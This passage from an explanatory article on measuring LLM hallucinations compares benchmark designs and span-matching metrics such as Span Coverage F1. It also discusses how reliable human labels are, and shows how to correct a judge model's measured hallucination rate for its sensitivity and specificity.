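Belikova and Rykov organise such differences by the origin of the text, the categories in the labels and the unit of scoring.

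Some benchmarks collect errors that models make while doing a normal task. Others provoke errors, as PsiloQA does by withholding the context a model needs to answer. Synthetic benchmarks such as HaluEval contain errors that a person or a model wrote on purpose, so the designer can fix the base rate at 50% and include rare kinds of error. But a detector may learn the style of the inserted errors, in which case a good score may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

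The categories matter because a yes-or-no label does not distinguish a contradiction from an unsupported addition. RAGTruth separates the two, and also separates obvious cases from subtle ones. FaithBench, a benchmark for summaries, has a category for benign hallucinations. A detector that finds only contradictions could score very well on one benchmark and poorly on another that consists mostly of unsupported additions.

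When the unit is a marked span, evaluators must also decide how closely two markings have to match. For Moreau's wrong prize date, one annotator might mark "1989" and another "in 1989". Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs in which two human annotators had marked the same text differently. In 22.3% of the pairs, one annotator's spans lay inside the other's, as "1989" lies inside "in 1989".

They propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside a marked one:

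precision = predicted spans that lie inside a marked span / all predicted spans

recall = marked spans that contain a predicted span / all marked spans

Span Coverage F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Character F1, the usual alternative, measures how many characters the two markings share. Exact F1 gives credit only if the boundaries are identical.

| Annotator marks | Detector marks | Exact F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
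|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 1989 | 1989 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1989 | in 1989 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| in 1989 | the last "9" | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first row shows what Span Coverage F1 is for, and the third shows its weakness. Belikova and Rykov tested this on 154 texts by marking only one character in each hallucinated span. Span Coverage F1 was a perfect 1.000, while character F1 was 0.057.

Belikova and Rykov also treated each annotator's marking as a prediction and scored it against the others. When the reference was the text that most of the other annotators had marked, Span Coverage F1 averaged 0.410 and character F1 averaged 0.653. When the reference was all the text that any of them had marked, Span Coverage F1 rose to 0.750 and character F1 fell to 0.568, although the human markings were the same. They recommend reporting the two metrics together, which seems sensible, since a detector that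 marks single characters would be of little use to an editor.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Testing a metric against human labels assumes that the labels are right. In their survey of 64 human evaluations, Schmidtová and colleagues found that many papers give readers little way to check this. They rated agreement between annotators as high in 20 of the 37 evaluations that reported it, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may not have reported it. The other 27 evaluations therefore probably include some with the lowest agreement.

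Other details were missing too. Five evaluations gave no definition of hallucination, and only 22 described any quality control, most often a pilot study. Guidelines were available for 46, but only six included examples. One definition reads in part "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves an annotator to guess what to do with a true but unsupported claim. (The surveyors did not measure agreement on their own coding of the papers either, though two of them rechecked it.)

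Errors in the labels can make a good metric look bad, especially when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are hallucinated, and annotators mislabel 10% of the hallucinated claims and 10% of the others. They will mark 14% of claims as hallucinated, but only about a third of those will be. A metric that was right about every claim would appear to miss about two thirds of the hallucinations.

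Two such annotators, working independently, would agree on 82% of claims, but their kappa would be only 0.25. A third person can settle the disagreements. Low agreement isn't always the annotators' fault. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that some cases are ambiguous, and they ask reviewers not to reject papers for honestly reporting low agreement.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

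A judge model's errors distort a hallucination rate in the same way as human errors do. *Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated units that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound units that it passes. Then:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

This relation underlies FActScore's estimator errors, but here it is written for hallucinated units instead of supported ones. The table uses a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

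| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged units that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 67% |
| 33% | 33.3% | 80% |
| 73% | 61.1% | 96% |

When 73% of sentences contain hallucinations, as in the SelfCheckGPT data, almost all of a judge's flags are correct. When only 5% do, which is closer to what a developer might hope for from a current model, 70% of an equally good judge's flags are false alarms, and the measured hallucination rate is nearly three times the true rate.

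If sensitivity and specificity are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 recovers the original 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. It estimates both error rates from a human-labelled sample and adds a confidence interval.

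*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a real judge, though for similarity between reviews of scientific papers, not for hallucination. Compared with human labels, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. These rates are good, so the correction is small, and a measured 10% becomes about 8%. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including some from two human reviewers, although the labelled sample had no such pairs. They say it is plausible but untested that the error rates carry over.

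The correction works badly when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply as the denominator shrinks. For the two FACTS Grounding judges, the error counts that Cheng and colleagues reported imply denominators of about 0.32 and 0.40, so each point of error in the measured rate would become roughly three points in the corrected rate.

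Even a good judge needs a large labelled sample if hallucinations are rare. Suppose people label 100 claims as sound and the judge passes 90 of them. Its true specificity could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%. With a measured hallucination rate of 13.5%, the corrected rate could then be from 0% to 11%, even if every other figure were exact. With 1,000 sound claims, the range would narrow to about 2% to 7%.

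If a judge flags nothing, a correction formula cannot recover the true rate of defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect and reported no defects at all on one dataset. The corrected rate for that dataset is zero or negative whatever the true rate is, and the paper concludes that only human labels could settle the matter. It also cautions that the judge's sensitivity was measured over kinds of defect, while the defect rates were calculated over conversation turns. An evaluator who scores claims needs error rates for claims, since a judge's sensitivity for whole responses may differ.

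### Validation on a new model or domain

A published agreement score is a reason to try a metric, but the metric still needs to be tested on the new data. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, its AUROC was 80% on that dataset, 60% on TruthfulQA and 52% on RAGTruth. When they trained it on RAGTruth, its AUROC on HaluBench was 31%, which means it usually ranked sound answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

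The accuracy of a judge that needs no training can also vary with the model being evaluated. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 5% of claims, but the second writes in a more technical style that lowers the judge's specificity from 90% to 85%. The measured rates would be 13.5% and about 18%, so a leaderboard would rank the first model higher even though their true rates are equal. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the first model would widen the gap, to 5% and about 12%.

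One way round this is to label some of the new model's own outputs and use them to adjust the judge's average. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 10,000 claims, and in a random sample of 400 it flags 13% while people flag 5%. Subtracting the 8-point difference gives a corrected rate of 5.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* discusses PPI++, a refined version of this correction that adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. PPI++ needs new human labels for every model, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old ones if the judge's error rates stay constant. The new labels seem worth collecting for a comparison between models.

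Before using a metric on a new model or domain, an evaluator should therefore do at least the following:

1. Draw a random sample of the new model's outputs on the real task, and divide it into the units that the metric will score.
2. Have two people label it independently, from a written definition with examples, and report their kappa.
3. Choose any threshold on one part of the sample, and measure sensitivity and specificity on the rest.
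4. Compare the metric with a rule that flags everything, one that flags nothing and, for a trained detector, a baseline that sees only the text.

The sample has to be large because, at a true rate of 5%, 400 claims contain only about 20 hallucinations. If the metric catches 16 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Labelling extra flagged claims is a quick way to measure how many flags are correct, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the metric missed. With the judge in the table above, an annotator would have to read about 87 unflagged claims to find one missed hallucination.

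The test results can also go out of date. A new version of the judge, a changed prompt, a different splitter or a new model under test with subtler mistakes can alter the error rates. A team that can't repeat the full test after every change could label a small random sample each time and redo the full test if the judge's errors have clearly shifted.
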